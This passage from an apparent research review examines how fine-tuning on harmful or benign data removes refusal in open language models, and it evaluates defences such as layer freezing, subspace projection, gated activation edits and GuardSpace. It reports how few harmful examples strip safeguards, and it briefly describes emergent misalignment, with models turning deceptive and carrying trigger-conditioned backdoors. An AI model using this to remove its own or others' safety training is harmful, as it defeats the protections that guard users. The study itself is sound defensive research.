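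All these runs used harmful examples from a single dataset. The result doesn't contradict SPPFT's reported success on ordinary data, where the training examples never reward compliance with a harmful request.

### Answers that neither refuse nor help

However, freezing reduced the rate of unsafe answers in all six models, while the control freeze had almost no effect except in Qwen. The reduction was small in Llama and large in OLMo-2-13B, where one run ended with only 23% of answers unsafe.

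The two measures disagree because the refusal test only searches the first 400 characters of an answer for phrases such as "I cannot" or "I apologize", while Llama Guard classifies the request and answer together as safe or unsafe. Freezing the lower layers raised the share of answers that contained no refusal phrase but that Llama Guard rated safe from 7% to 30% (535 of 1,800).

These answers had a median length of 55 words, all but one passed a check for degenerate text, and two thirds contained a legal or ethical warning. When asked for a program to steal a company's data, for example, the frozen Llama model repeated the request and added that doing so is illegal and unethical. Many of these answers are deflections in Cao and colleagues' sense, so the unsafe rate is the better guide to what an ill-intentioned user could obtain. By that measure, freezing helped but left the models far less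 safe than they were before fine-tuning, when at most 9% of any model's answers were unsafe.

Given this disagreement, Wei and colleagues may have missed a similar improvement in their earlier work, because they scored their frozen models by refusal phrases alone.

### A few harmful examples among ordinary data

Freezing worked much better with fewer harmful examples. The number needed to remove refusal varies between models, so Lee and colleagues used a different small number for each. This table shows refusal rates.

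| Model | Harmful examples | Nothing frozen | Lower layers frozen | Control freeze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5 | 0–5% | 91–96% | 16–24% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 25 | 10–18% | 95–98% | 30–50% |
| Tulu-3-8B | 25 | 1–5% | 21–52% | 1–5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 25 | 0–2% | 33–60% | 26–35% |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 10 | 5–13% | 85–93% | 80–87% |

With layers frozen, Llama and OLMo-2-7B refused almost as often after fine-tuning as before, and the control shows that the position of the frozen layers mattered. Tulu and Qwen were only partly protected. On Yi, freezing either end of the network worked about equally well, so the result gives little evidence about where refusal is located. Even without any defence, OLMo-2-13B kept refusing after fine-tuning on 5 or 10 harmful examples. Llama's protection held at 10 examples but had collapsed by 25.

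A provider is more likely to receive a dataset with a few harmful examples than one that is entirely harmful. Lee and colleagues simulated this by fine-tuning Llama on 100 examples, of which 5%, 15% or 35% were harmful. At 5%, the model with layers 0 to 17 frozen refused 74% to 92% of harmful requests, compared with 0% to 10% with nothing frozen and 2% to 6% with the control freeze. Only 8% to 16% of the partly frozen model's answers were unsafe. It also learned the customer's task nearly as well as the model with nothing frozen. Its average error on held-out answers fell from 1.94 to between 1.52 and 1.56, compared with 1.44 to 1.53 for the model with nothing frozen.

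At 15%, refusal fell to between 8% and 14%, and 42% to 66% of the answers were unsafe. At 35%, refusal was at most 4%. The frozen model learned the task equally well at all three levels.

We can't tell from these mixtures whether freezing depends on the share of harmful examples or on their number. A 5% share of 100 examples is only five, and freezing also held on Llama when the data was five harmful examples and nothing else. At the same share, a customer dataset of 5,000 examples would contain 250 harmful ones, and freezing would probably fail there if the number is what matters. Replay seems to tolerate far more contamination, since dark experience replay still worked on Alssum and colleagues' 10% mixture, though with a different model and different tests. Freezing is more practical in one respect, because it needs no safety examples once the provider has chosen the layers.

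### Training the remaining layers is enough

Lee and colleagues then patched the models that had lost refusal despite the freeze. Frozen layers are identical in both models, so patching one has no effect. Refusal can recover only when a layer above the frozen ones is patched, and how far above them it recovers is informative.

In Llama, freezing layers 0 to 17 moved the restoration depth from layer 15 to layer 27 or 28, and patching layers 18, 21 and 24 restored almost nothing. Freezing layers 0 to 23 moved it to about layer 29 or 30. Freezing only layers 0 to 5 left it at layer 15, so it moved far only when the frozen layers included layer 15.

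Patching in the other direction supported this. When Lee and colleagues inserted the damaged model's activations into the original Llama at layer 28, its refusal rate fell from at least 93% to zero. When they inserted activations from a model fine-tuned on harmless data, the rate was still 78% to 85%.

This is strong evidence that training can remove refusal in different ways. In the run with nothing frozen, training also changed layers 18 to 31, but those layers could still produce refusals when they received the original model's activations from layer 15. After the freeze, changing only those upper layers was enough to remove refusal. The weights changed less in total than in the unfrozen run, but each trainable matrix changed more.

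The other five models provide weaker evidence of relocation, because Lee and colleagues tested only one boundary in each. The restoration depth moved to two or three layers above the boundary in Tulu and both OLMo models, four in Yi, and four to nine in Qwen. In several of these models, it had started close to the boundary.

Freezing all but the last layer worked in some models. OLMo-2-7B still refused 66% to 73% of harmful requests and OLMo-2-13B refused 90% to 96%, with no unsafe answers. Llama, Tulu, Qwen and Yi refused at most 13%. Qwen's answers were still almost never unsafe, which is another case of harmless answers without a refusal phrase. A customer might find freezing this many layers too restrictive, since a single trainable layer leaves little room to learn a new task. Freezing only a block in the middle of the network also leaves the layers below it trainable. When only the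 bottom four layers were trainable, refusal fell to 32% or less in all six models and at least half of the answers were unsafe.

### The signal survives but its threshold slips

The models still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones internally after they stopped refusing. Lee and colleagues trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, on the original model's residual stream and applied it unchanged to the version fine-tuned on 100 harmful examples. They evaluated the probe by the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), the probability that it scores a random harmful prompt higher than a random harmless one, which is 0.5 for guessing. Across the six models and four depths in each, the AUROC was between 0.75 and 0.995.

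A probe also needs a threshold above which it classifies a prompt as harmful, and the old threshold often gave poor accuracy. Accuracy ranged from 50% to 95% and was 60% or lower in 49 of 72 cases. A probe can still rank prompts correctly while misclassifying many of them. Suppose the original model gives harmless prompts a score of −2 and harmful ones +2, with the threshold at zero. If fine-tuning lowers every score by 4, the harmful prompts still rank above the harmless ones, at −2 against −6, but the probe now classifies them all as harmless. In the experiments, too, accuracy was generally lowest where the scores had moved furthest.

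A provider could partly repair this by resetting the threshold, which requires only harmless prompts. Lee and colleagues set it so that 95% of a sample of harmless prompts scored below it. On new prompts, average accuracy for Llama rose from 60% to 71%, counting harmful and harmless prompts equally. That is still well below what the probe's ranking of prompts would allow, and resetting the threshold improved the probe without making the model refuse. Any detector that reads a model's internal state would need at least this much checking after each fine-tuning run.

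The surviving ranking is also weaker evidence of intact safety training than it appears. Base models without safety training separated the same prompts almost as well, with AUROCs of 0.91 to 0.94 compared with 0.95 to 0.98 for their safety-trained versions, so most of the signal comes from pretraining. The same caution applies to Cao and colleagues' classifier results.

### How much of the loss is overwriting

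Overwriting seems to explain part of the damage. After fine-tuning on five harmful examples, Llama kept refusing when its lower layers were frozen, but mostly stopped when the control freeze left those layers trainable. Li and Kim's partial success with benign fine-tuning also fits this explanation. They found that after training on Dolly, more than half of the units that had contributed only to safety also contributed to general tasks, and that freezing prevented much of this change.

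After heavier training, models stopped refusing even though the parts that researchers had identified as carrying refusal were intact. Some overwriting could still be involved, because the frozen layers contain only part of the process that turns a request into a refusal. Lee and colleagues found that removing the original model's refusal direction at the final layer alone was enough to stop it refusing, so training the upper layers could have overwritten a later step. Wei and colleagues' results are harder to explain this way, because they chose the frozen weights individually instead of by layer. Even with the most safety-relevant two thirds of the model frozen, it answered 85% of harmful requests without a refusal phrase after training on 50 harmless examples.

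The probe's threshold slipped because fine-tuning had shifted the activations the probe received, even though its own weights never changed. Frozen refusal units, like those in the maths tutor, could fail for the same reason. Besides protecting them, the provider would have to limit how far the tutor's own units can shift the residual stream when a pupil asks for something harmful.

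## Whether safety has weight directions of its own

Freezing works on whole parts of a model, such as neurons and layers, but the effects of safety training may not be confined to particular parts. Safety training might raise thousands of weights slightly and lower thousands of others in a fixed pattern, so that the pattern is specific to safety even though no single weight is. Such a pattern is a direction in weight space, the space of all possible settings of the weights, and several directions together span a subspace. If safety had its own subspace, a provider could stop fine-tuning from moving the model within it and leave every neuron free to learn in other ways. Gating's second condition, that the old and new skills can be kept in separate parts, would then hold even in a dense model with no idle units.

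### How to build a safety subspace

If a model had only two weights, each version of it would be a point on a plane. In this example, the base model, before safety training, is at (1, 1), and the safety-trained model is at (4, 5). The step from the first to the second is (3, 4), which has length 5. Dividing it by 5 gives a vector of length 1, $u=(0.6,\,0.8)$, and the line in this direction is the supposed safety subspace.

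A customer's fine-tuning then moves the model by $\Delta=(2,\,1)$. Projection splits this update into a part along the line and a part at right angles to it:

$$(u\cdot\Delta)\,u=2\times(0.6,\,0.8)=(1.2,\,1.6),\qquad \Delta-(1.2,\,1.6)=(0.8,\,-0.6).$$

Projecting the update (2, 1) into the subspace keeps only (1.2, 1.6), and projecting it out keeps only (0.8, −0.6). A mask can remove only components that lie along the weight axes. For example, freezing the first weight would leave (0, 1).

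In a real model, the difference between the aligned and base versions of a weight matrix is itself a matrix. A standard technique, singular value decomposition, breaks it into directions and ranks them by how much of the change each one accounts for. The top $k$ directions become the columns of a matrix $U_k$, and the two projections are

$$\Delta_{\text{in}}=U_kU_k^{\top}\Delta,\qquad \Delta_{\text{out}}=\Delta-U_kU_k^{\top}\Delta .$$

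### The same directions help with maths

*Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct* (Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such directions are specific to safety, using two Llama and three Qwen-2.5 models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. Some subspaces came from the difference between a developer's chat model and its base model. Others came from base models that the researchers had trained only on safe answers. This training leaves out most of what a chat model learns about following instructions.

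They fine-tuned the models on 20,000 maths problems, on 4,000 harmful requests with harmful answers, or on a mixture in which 20% of the examples were harmful. They measured usefulness by accuracy on GSM8K, and harmfulness by having GPT-4o-mini score answers to AdvBench requests from 1 (harmless) to 5.

If the subspace were specific to safety, it should contain a larger share of the squared length of harmful updates than of useful ones. In the two-weight example, this share is 80%. In the real models, the share grew steadily with the number of directions in the subspace. It was about the same for harmful and useful updates, and random subspaces gave similar results.

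Ponkshe and colleagues then kept only the part of each update inside the subspace and tested the resulting model. The table shows the results of keeping half of the directions, either the highest-ranked half or a random half. Each cell gives maths accuracy after maths training, followed by the harmfulness score after harmful training.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | Whole update | Top half | Random half |
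|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 13% / 2.80 | 36% / 4.07 | 25% / 3.51 | 23% / 3.37 |
| Llama-2-7B | 20% / 1.74 | 30% / 3.41 | 26% / 2.61 | 25% / 2.09 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 47% / 1.55 | 61% / 2.09 | 55% / 1.92 | 53% / 1.78 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 61% / 1.47 | 72% / 2.16 | 65% / 1.81 | 64% / 1.62 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 74% / 1.30 | 81% / 2.12 | 76% / 1.66 | 74% / 1.53 |

The top directions made both kinds of training more effective. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that weight changes in these directions have the most effect on behaviour, whatever the behaviour.

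The top directions may still be slightly specific to safety, however. In Llama-2-7B, the top half of the directions preserved 52% of the rise in harmfulness, compared with 21% for a random half, while for maths the shares were 60% and 50%. In four of the five models, choosing the top directions instead of random ones raised harm by more than it raised maths, relative to the full effect of training. This is weak evidence because the maths gains are small and rounded, but it suggests that the result is stronger evidence against a clean separation than against any separation at all.

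Fine-tuning Qwen-2.5-7B on the mixed data raised its maths accuracy from 74% to 81% and its harmfulness score from 1.30 to 1.96. A useful filter would reverse the rise in harmfulness and keep the gain in accuracy, but when Ponkshe and colleagues projected the safety directions out of the update, both fell together. A random filter would have worked slightly better, because removing the top directions lowered accuracy more than removing random ones and reduced harmfulness at about the same rate.

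They also compared the main directions of different updates. If $Q_1$ and $Q_2$ hold the main directions of two updates, the overlap is

$$\frac{\lVert Q_1^{\top}Q_2\rVert_F^2}{\min(k_1,k_2)},$$

where $k_1$ and $k_2$ are the numbers of directions and the top line is the sum of the squared entries. The score is 0 when the two sets are at right angles and 1 when one contains the other. Safety training and harmful training push refusal in opposite ways, so if safety had its own subspace, those two updates should share it. Their overlap was above chance but never the largest, in any layer of any model. With the developers' own chat models, the useful and harmful updates overlapped most.

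Part of that similarity may come from the training recipe, because the researchers produced both updates with the same short fine-tuning run, while the developers' alignment involved much more training. The recipe is a poorer explanation for the models the researchers safety-trained themselves, where the maths update overlapped most with the safety update and much less with the harmful one. The results also held when they used direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers.

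### Shared directions can still carry a safety signal

Ponkshe and colleagues extended the comparison from weights to activations, which they recorded on 5,000 maths prompts and two sets of 5,000 harmful prompts. Activations from the two harmful sets did not consistently overlap more with each other than with those from the maths set, so they conclude that safety is not linearly separable in activation space either.

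That conclusion goes too far, because two groups can share a direction and still be easy to separate. If harmful prompts score +2 along some direction and harmless ones −2, as in the earlier probe example, both groups span the same line and their overlap is 1, the maximum, yet a threshold at zero separates them perfectly. Overlap compares the directions two groups use, but not their positions along those directions. This is how the linear probes in Lee and colleagues' experiments could distinguish harmful from harmless prompts so well, even though the two kinds of prompt may share most of their main directions.

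Direct evidence shows that such a direction affects behaviour as well as carrying information. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found a refusal direction in each of 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. Erasing it from the residual stream stopped the model from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones. The single direction is a simplification, though. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) identifies different directions for eleven kinds of refusal and non-compliance, which share a core set of features but also have some of their own.

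The weight experiments are also limited because they tested particular linear subspaces and ranked directions by how much training had changed them. A set of neurons is also a subspace, but one aligned with the coordinate axes. A few neurons whose weights changed little could matter a great deal to refusal and still rank near the bottom. Yu and colleagues' refusal circuits, which contain less than 1% of a model's parameters, might be an example.

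Safety could also be separate in a nonlinear way. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that represents a model's activations as a few active features from a very long list. The active features vary with the input, so the autoencoder can separate concepts that share neurons and directions. *Interpretable Safety Alignment via SAE-Constructed Low-Rank Subspace Adaptation* (2025) argues that safety is entangled with unrelated concepts in ordinary activations, and uses autoencoder features to find a less entangled subspace for safety training.

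### Gated edits that avoid the refusal directions

Safety-aware gated editing (SAGE) is the published method closest to gating a model to protect its refusals. Two ICLR 2026 papers describe it, *Safe Downstream Adaptation of LLMs via Refusal-Orthogonal Gated Editing* and *Refusal-Orthogonal Gated Editing for Safer Localized LLM Adaptation*. SAGE estimates a small refusal subspace in the model's activations. It then freezes all the original weights and learns the customer's task by editing the activations only in directions at right angles to that subspace.

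The edits are sparse and gated, and they can multiply an activation or add to it. This description closely matches a method called JoLA, which Lai, Fraser and Titov (2025) introduced in *Joint Localization and Activation Editing for Low-Resource Fine-Tuning*. JoLA edits the outputs of attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens. If a head's output is $z$, the edited output is

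$$z'=(1+g_m m)\odot z+g_a a .$$

Here $m$ rescales each entry of $z$, $a$ is added to it, and $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication. The gates $g_m$ and $g_a$ lie between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the gates together with the edits and penalises every gate that isn't exactly zero, so most heads end up unedited. With 200 training examples per task, JoLA brought Llama-3.1-8B to 70.6% on common-sense reasoning, versus 66.6% for LoRA, so edits this small can teach a model a modest task.

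Unlike in XdG, a closed gate here switches off only the edit, and the head still works as before. The gates determine where the model changes and stay fixed after training, so the system doesn't have to identify the context of each request. A maths tutor built this way would still have all the components it uses to refuse requests active when the pupil asks about the pipe bomb.

The right-angle constraint is what should keep the edits from interfering. With a single refusal direction $r$ of length one, a simple way to enforce it is to correct each edit $e=z'-z$ before applying it:

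$$e\leftarrow e-(r\cdot e)\,r .$$

The activation's reading along $r$ is then the same with the edit as without it.

In the experiments, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct learned two harmless tasks from small datasets, answering science questions (ARC) and yes-or-no questions about a passage (BoolQ). SAGE matched other methods reasonably well on these tasks and on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge. On three sets of harmful requests (StrongREJECT, AdvBench and JailbreakBench), it had consistently lower attack success rates than standard lightweight fine-tuning and the same kind of editing without the constraint. The comparison with unconstrained editing suggests that the direction of the edits matters as well as their small number.

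The evidence is still narrow, since it comes from one model and two short-answer tasks. Part of the benefit could also be that the model stays better at conversation, since Vishnubhotla and colleagues saw single-letter answers after training on ARC.

*RefusalGuard* uses a softer version of the same idea. It also freezes the model and learns edits to its activations, but it adds a penalty on the part of each edit that falls inside the refusal subspace:

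$$L=L_{\text{task}}+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\,\bigl\lVert P_{\text{ref}}\,(\tilde h-h)\bigr\rVert^2 ,$$

where $h$ and $\tilde h$ are the activations before and after the edit, $P_{\text{ref}}$ projects onto the subspace, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Across Llama, Gemma and Qwen models, it kept attack success rates close to those of the original models.

Neither method guarantees that refusal is independent of the new task. An edit at right angles to the refusal direction could still make compliance outweigh refusal, as with the maths tutor. Later layers also combine directions nonlinearly, so a change in one can alter the effect of another. *RefusalGuard* cites evidence that two directions at right angles can still interact in this way. Updates that start at right angles to the refusal direction also may not stay that way as training continues.

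### Adapters that stay silent on harmful prompts

GuardSpace, also from ICLR 2026, has the most impressive numbers of these methods. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation*, start by running several hundred harmful prompts through the safety-trained model and collecting the inputs $x$ that each weight matrix receives. They then look for directions that these inputs hardly use, called the null space, and build a projector $P$ onto them. The adapter acts only through this projector, so on a prompt like those in the sample

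$$(W+BAP)\,x\approx Wx .$$

When a request resembles the sampled harmful ones, the adapter adds almost nothing, however much training changes $A$ and $B$, so the original weights produce the answer. The inputs from a maths question have components outside the harmful sample's directions, which the adapter can use. This is similar to the tutor with a detector that restores the original model, except that the test is a fixed linear algebra operation inside every layer.

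GuardSpace's second component decomposes each weight matrix according to how strongly its parts respond to harmful prompts, freezes the parts that respond most, and starts the adapter from those that respond least. Zhang and colleagues tested the components separately on customer data in which 10% of the examples were harmful. The table gives the share of harmful answers after fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning, the share was 4.4% for Llama and 10.4% for Mistral.

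| Method | Llama-2-7B, maths | Llama-2-7B, news topics | Mistral-7B, maths | Mistral-7B, news topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LoRA | 56.0% | 17.6% | 60.0% | 54.8% |
| Frozen safety parts only | 52.0% | 58.8% | 61.6% | 57.6% |
| Projector only | 5.2% | 6.0% | 14.8% | 16.4% |
| Both | 3.6% | 2.4% | 12.4% | 11.6% |

Freezing the parts of the weights that looked relevant to safety gave almost no protection on its own, and in one case the model became far more harmful. This agrees with Ponkshe and colleagues' results and with the earlier experiments on frozen neurons. Nearly all the protection came from limiting the adapter's response to harmful prompts.

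GuardSpace preserved safety without hurting performance on the customer's task. Llama-2-7B scored 28.0% on GSM8K with GuardSpace and 23.8% with ordinary LoRA. When 20% of the training data was harmful, it gave harmful answers to 2.4% of requests with GuardSpace and 60.0% with LoRA. With 10% harmful data, the newer Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 12.0% of requests after GuardSpace training, compared with 9.6% before fine-tuning and 74.0% after LoRA.

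The protection depends on the sample of harmful prompts. A projector built from 120 prompts left 24.8% of answers harmful, while one built from 220 left 4.4%. The guarantee is probably only approximate in practice. The thousands of tokens in several hundred prompts may use every direction at least slightly, so the method would have to treat very small values as zero. A harmful request phrased unlike any in the sample might also still reach the adapter. Even so, collecting harmful prompts is easier than collecting the safe answers that replay requires.

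AsFT uses the direction from the base weights to the aligned weights, as Ponkshe and colleagues did, but penalises every part of an update that lies outside it. In *AsFT*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used the method to train Llama-2-7B-Chat to classify news stories, with between 0% and 20% harmful examples in the data. On average, 4.1% of answers were harmful, compared with 21.5% after ordinary LoRA training, and accuracy was about the same. In Zhang and colleagues' tests on maths with 20% harmful data, 20.8% of answers were harmful after AsFT, so it seems less robust than GuardSpace.

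Yang and colleagues justify the penalty by showing that harmful updates are almost at right angles to the alignment direction, with an average cosine similarity of 0.0006, compared with 0.0085 for random updates. But both numbers are close to zero, and a useful update could have just as little overlap with the alignment direction as a harmful one. In a space with so many dimensions, nearly any update lies mostly outside a narrow subspace. The penalty may therefore help partly by limiting how much the weights change overall.

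Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models*, argue that a defence has to constrain weights and activations together. For a layer with weights $W_0$ and input $h_0$, small changes $\Delta W$ and $\Delta h$ alter the sum that the layer computes by roughly

$$W_0\,\Delta h+\Delta W\,h_0 .$$

Protecting the weights removes only the second term, which is why the maths tutor's frozen safety units could still fail. This argument has a gap, because a layer's input changes only if something changed in an earlier layer. If no layer's response to a harmful prompt changed, no activation would shift. In realistic cases, though, the weight constraint is approximate or covers only some of the layers, so it matters to protect both the weights and the activations.

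The method applies a projector like GuardSpace's to part of each feedforward block. During training, it also runs harmful prompts through the model and penalises changes in the safety-related features that a sparse autoencoder found. This resembles dark experience replay, but uses internal features instead of output scores. Across four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the combination gave the lowest harmful scores of the defences tested, with little effect on task accuracy.

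### How both results can be true

The negative and positive results concern different operations on the same weights. Ponkshe and colleagues' projection multiplies an update from the left, which limits the directions in which a layer's output can change. GuardSpace multiplies the update from the right, which limits the inputs that trigger a change. Refusing a request and solving an equation both involve producing fluent text, so they may well use many of the same output directions, but their inputs are easier to tell apart.

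Timing also matters. Ponkshe and colleagues removed directions from an update after training, when the model's new skill already depended on them. GuardSpace and AsFT apply their constraints throughout training, so the model can learn the task in a different way. The same flexibility means that training can still remove refusal in a different way, as it did when Lee and colleagues froze the lower layers.

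Evidence for partial separation in weight space also comes from the reverse problem, in which safety training damages a model's general ability. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, compute gradients on a few small sets of general tasks and combine their directions into a matrix $U$. They then remove those directions from every safety gradient $g$:

$$\tilde g=g-UU^{\top}g .$$

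Safety and general ability do not seem to use exactly the same directions. If they did, protecting the directions for general ability would leave none for learning safety, yet the average improvement across safety and general tests rose from 34.0% to 42.7% on Qwen2.5-7B and from 19.7% to 33.0% on Llama-3.1-8B. The protected subspace is tiny, with at most one direction for each set of tasks, and the method recalculates it regularly during training. So two skills can be separate enough to reduce interference at each step without each having a permanent set of directions. For gating, this favours a mask that depends on the input or changes during training over one that a provider fixes in advance.

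All these subspaces come from refusals or harmful requests, but fine-tuning can also change how a model behaves when nobody asks for anything harmful. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o and several open models to write insecure code without telling the user. The models then sometimes gave malicious advice or acted deceptively in conversations unrelated to programming. A projector built from harmful requests might not prevent this, because the adapter remains active on ordinary questions. When the researchers trained a model to write insecure code only after a particular trigger, the wider misbehaviour also appeared only after the trigger. Ordinary training had tied a broad change in behaviour to a context without a built-in gate.

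## How harmless training data undoes refusal

Choosing between these constraints would be easier if researchers knew why harmless examples weaken refusal. Two papers from 2026 offer different explanations. In *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, Springer, Lee and colleagues argue that fine-tuning drifts into a few weight directions that refusal depends on, even when it starts in others. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo and colleagues argue that the model still computes a signal to refuse, but that a stronger signal to comply outweighs it at the output. A gate could in principle prevent the drift, which is a form of overwriting, but it would help less if the refusal signal is intact and outweighed.

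### Why a random update would do little harm

Springer and colleagues treat safety training as a set of skills. Each skill has its own requests and ideal answers, and the model's score on it is the average log probability that it gives to those answers. To estimate how much of a skill a small weight change $\Delta\theta$ destroys, they use the Fisher information in its full matrix form:

$$F=\mathbb{E}\left[\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)^{\top}\right],\qquad \text{loss of skill}\approx\tfrac12\,\Delta\theta^{\top}F\,\Delta\theta .$$

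Here $x$ is one of the skill's requests and $y$ is an answer drawn from the model. Elastic weight consolidation uses only the diagonal of this matrix, which treats each weight separately. The full matrix also covers combinations of weights. Its eigenvectors are directions in weight space, and each eigenvalue is the direction's sharpness, meaning how quickly the skill degrades when the weights move that way. Moving the weights by 0.1 along a direction with eigenvalue 100 degrades the skill by $\tfrac12\times100\times0.01=0.5$, compared with 0.00005 for a direction with eigenvalue 0.01.

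Suppose a skill is sensitive to only $d$ of the $n$ directions in weight space. On average, a random update has $d/n$ of its squared length in those directions. With 1,000 sensitive directions and eight billion weights, that is one part in eight million, so random updates would be practically harmless. Real fine-tuning does far more damage, so its updates must lie in the sensitive directions much more than random updates do.

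### How training turns towards the sensitive directions

Springer and colleagues' explanation is the Alignment Instability Condition, which has three parts:

1. **Low-rank sensitivity.** A few directions have eigenvalues of at least $\lambda$, and all the other eigenvalues add up to almost nothing.
2. **Initial orthogonality.** The first fine-tuning gradient $g$ has almost no component in those directions.
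3. **Curvature coupling.** As the weights move, the gradient turns towards the sensitive directions. Formally, $\lVert F^{1/2}P\,\nabla g\,g\rVert\ge\gamma$, where $P$ projects onto the sensitive directions and $\nabla g\,g$ measures how the gradient changes as training follows it.

A model with two weights, $a$ and $b$, both starting at zero, is enough to show the effect. Refusal depends only on $b$ and falls by $\tfrac12b^2$ as $b$ moves away from zero. The error on the customer's task is $-a-ab$. While $a$ is zero, changing $b$ doesn't affect this error, so training raises only $a$. Once $a$ is positive, raising $b$ also lowers the error, so training raises both. After a short time $t$, $a$ is about $t$ and $b$ is about $t^2/2$, so refusal has fallen by about $t^4/8$.

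The general argument takes the same steps. Treat training as a smooth path that always follows the negative gradient from the starting weights $\theta^*$. For small $t$,

$$\theta(t)-\theta^*\approx -t\,g+\frac{t^2}{2}\,\nabla g\,g .$$

Initial orthogonality nearly removes the first term from the sensitive directions. Curvature coupling makes the second term's contribution at least $\gamma t^2/2$, measured in units that already include sharpness. The loss of skill is half the square of this drift:

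$$\text{loss of skill}\;\gtrsim\;\frac12\left(\frac{\gamma t^2}{2}\right)^2=\frac{\gamma^2t^4}{8}.$$

This lower bound grows with $t^4$, so doubling the training time $t$ multiplies it by 16. A provider who checked refusal very early in training might therefore find nothing wrong shortly before refusal deteriorated. If the first gradient already points into the sensitive directions, the damage starts sooner and grows with $t^2$.

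Springer and colleagues conclude that a projection away from the sensitive directions reflects those directions at only one point in training unless the trainer keeps updating it, and they cite GuardSpace as an example. This criticism applies more to a filter on the first few gradients than to GuardSpace, whose projector restricts the adapter at every step. The remaining danger for GuardSpace is that the directions that matter for refusal change while the projector stays the same.

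### From the theorem to real fine-tuning

The theorem assumes that the original model gives exactly the ideal distribution of answers. No real chat model does, although a weaker assumption about the local shape of the loss also suffices. The theorem also assumes infinitesimal steps along the exact gradient, whereas real training takes larger steps on small batches and usually uses momentum. The result holds only for a short initial period, whose length the theorem doesn't specify.

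The proof of the $t^4$ result also has a gap. Its approximation of the skill loss leaves an error that can grow as $t^3$, which is larger than $t^4$ for small $t$. This can matter in the two-weight model. Suppose refusal stays intact anywhere on the curve $b=a^2/2$, so that the loss is $\tfrac12(b-a^2/2)^2$. At the starting point only $b$ is sensitive, as before, and all three parts of the condition hold. But training now follows the safe curve so closely that the loss grows only as $t^8$. An appendix to the paper allows the sensitive directions to rotate during training, but only if the coupling is stronger than the rotation, which it isn't in this example. The theorem describes a plausible way for harmless training to cause damage, but its exponent isn't a reliable forecast of how much.

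Springer and colleagues estimated the Fisher matrix for each weight matrix from 100 safe answers, after compressing the gradients to 4,096 dimensions. The eigenvalues fell off steeply in every layer. Some of this decline was inevitable, because a matrix built from 100 gradients can have at most 100 nonzero eigenvalues, but the decline was steep even among the largest eigenvalues.

They then fine-tuned two small models on seven datasets and had Gemini 2.5 Flash score the models' answers to 520 harmful requests on a scale from 1 (safe) to 5. The table gives the scores for Llama-3.2-3B.

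| Training data | Full fine-tuning | LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| Dialogue summaries | 1.77 | 1.10 |
| 100 random GSM8K problems | 1.38 | 1.10 |
| 100 random Alpaca examples | 1.76 | 1.31 |
| 100 Alpaca examples selected to damage safety | 3.70 | 1.18 |
| Risky financial advice | 3.82 | 4.71 |
| Bad medical advice | 3.65 | 2.46 |
| 100 harmful requests with compliant answers | 4.51 | 4.89 |

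Two of the LoRA scores are no higher than the original model's, although Springer and colleagues write that all fine-tuning increased harmfulness. Qwen3-1.7B was more fragile, and its harmfulness score rose from 1.24 to 3.42 after full fine-tuning on the 100 maths problems and to 3.63 after LoRA.

To link damage to geometry, Springer and colleagues computed an overlap score by putting the total weight change into the quadratic formula in place of $\Delta\theta$. With full fine-tuning, the score separated the dangerous datasets from the benign ones, except for the selected Alpaca examples. With LoRA, it didn't clearly separate them. The score is based on where the weights ended up, so it doesn't establish whether curvature caused them to move there. They did not plot damage against training time or measure $\gamma$, which takes too much computation for models of this size.

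Cao and colleagues recorded damage over time, though for another purpose. In the runs that ended with weakened refusal, compliance with harmful requests rose by 22 points over 200 steps, and 9 of those points came in the first 25 steps. If the rise had followed $t^4$ throughout, only 1/4,096 of it would have occurred by step 25. Compliance isn't the same quantity as log probability, so this doesn't contradict the theorem, but any accelerating phase must have ended within a few dozen steps.

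### What a mask would change

Springer and colleagues don't discuss masks, but their equations imply that a hard mask on updates keeps frozen weights from drifting, no matter how long training lasts or how strong the coupling is. In the first version of the two-weight model, freezing $b$ would protect refusal completely.

Real sensitive directions probably combine frozen and free weights. Suppose refusal depends on $0.6a+0.8b$, and the customer's data push $(a,\,b)$ by $(0.8,\,-0.6)$. Without a mask, the two contributions cancel, since $0.6\times0.8-0.8\times0.6=0$, and refusal is unaffected. If a mask freezes $b$, only $a$ changes, which moves the model 0.48 along the sensitive direction, and the damage grows with $t^2$ from the first step. This is an unlucky case, and a mask would often block harmful movement too. Still, a mask that selects weights one at a time is poorly suited to a skill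 that depends on combinations of them.

The sensitive directions can also shift. The Fisher matrix depends on all the weights, so a free weight that didn't affect refusal at the start may begin to affect it as the others change. The provider could recompute the mask during training, but that would require safety examples, which it could instead use directly for replay.

XdG avoids both problems because a weight attached to an inactive unit cannot affect the current task, whatever value later training gives it. A mask that only blocks updates does not guarantee this.

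### Refusal collapses after a hundred examples

Guo and colleagues used larger models and measured behaviour first. They took Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, both as released and after extra safety training on either 256 or about 10,000 examples. They then fine-tuned every version on Alpaca using full fine-tuning, LoRA and adaptive sharpness-aware minimisation (ASAM), which updates all the weights but is designed to find solutions whose error stays low when the weights shift slightly. Each cell shows the attack success rate after fine-tuning on 100 examples, then after 5,000.

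| Model and extra safety training | Before | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | ASAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, none | 6.2% | 75.4% / 71.2% | 2.4% / 44.8% | 63.3% / 68.5% |
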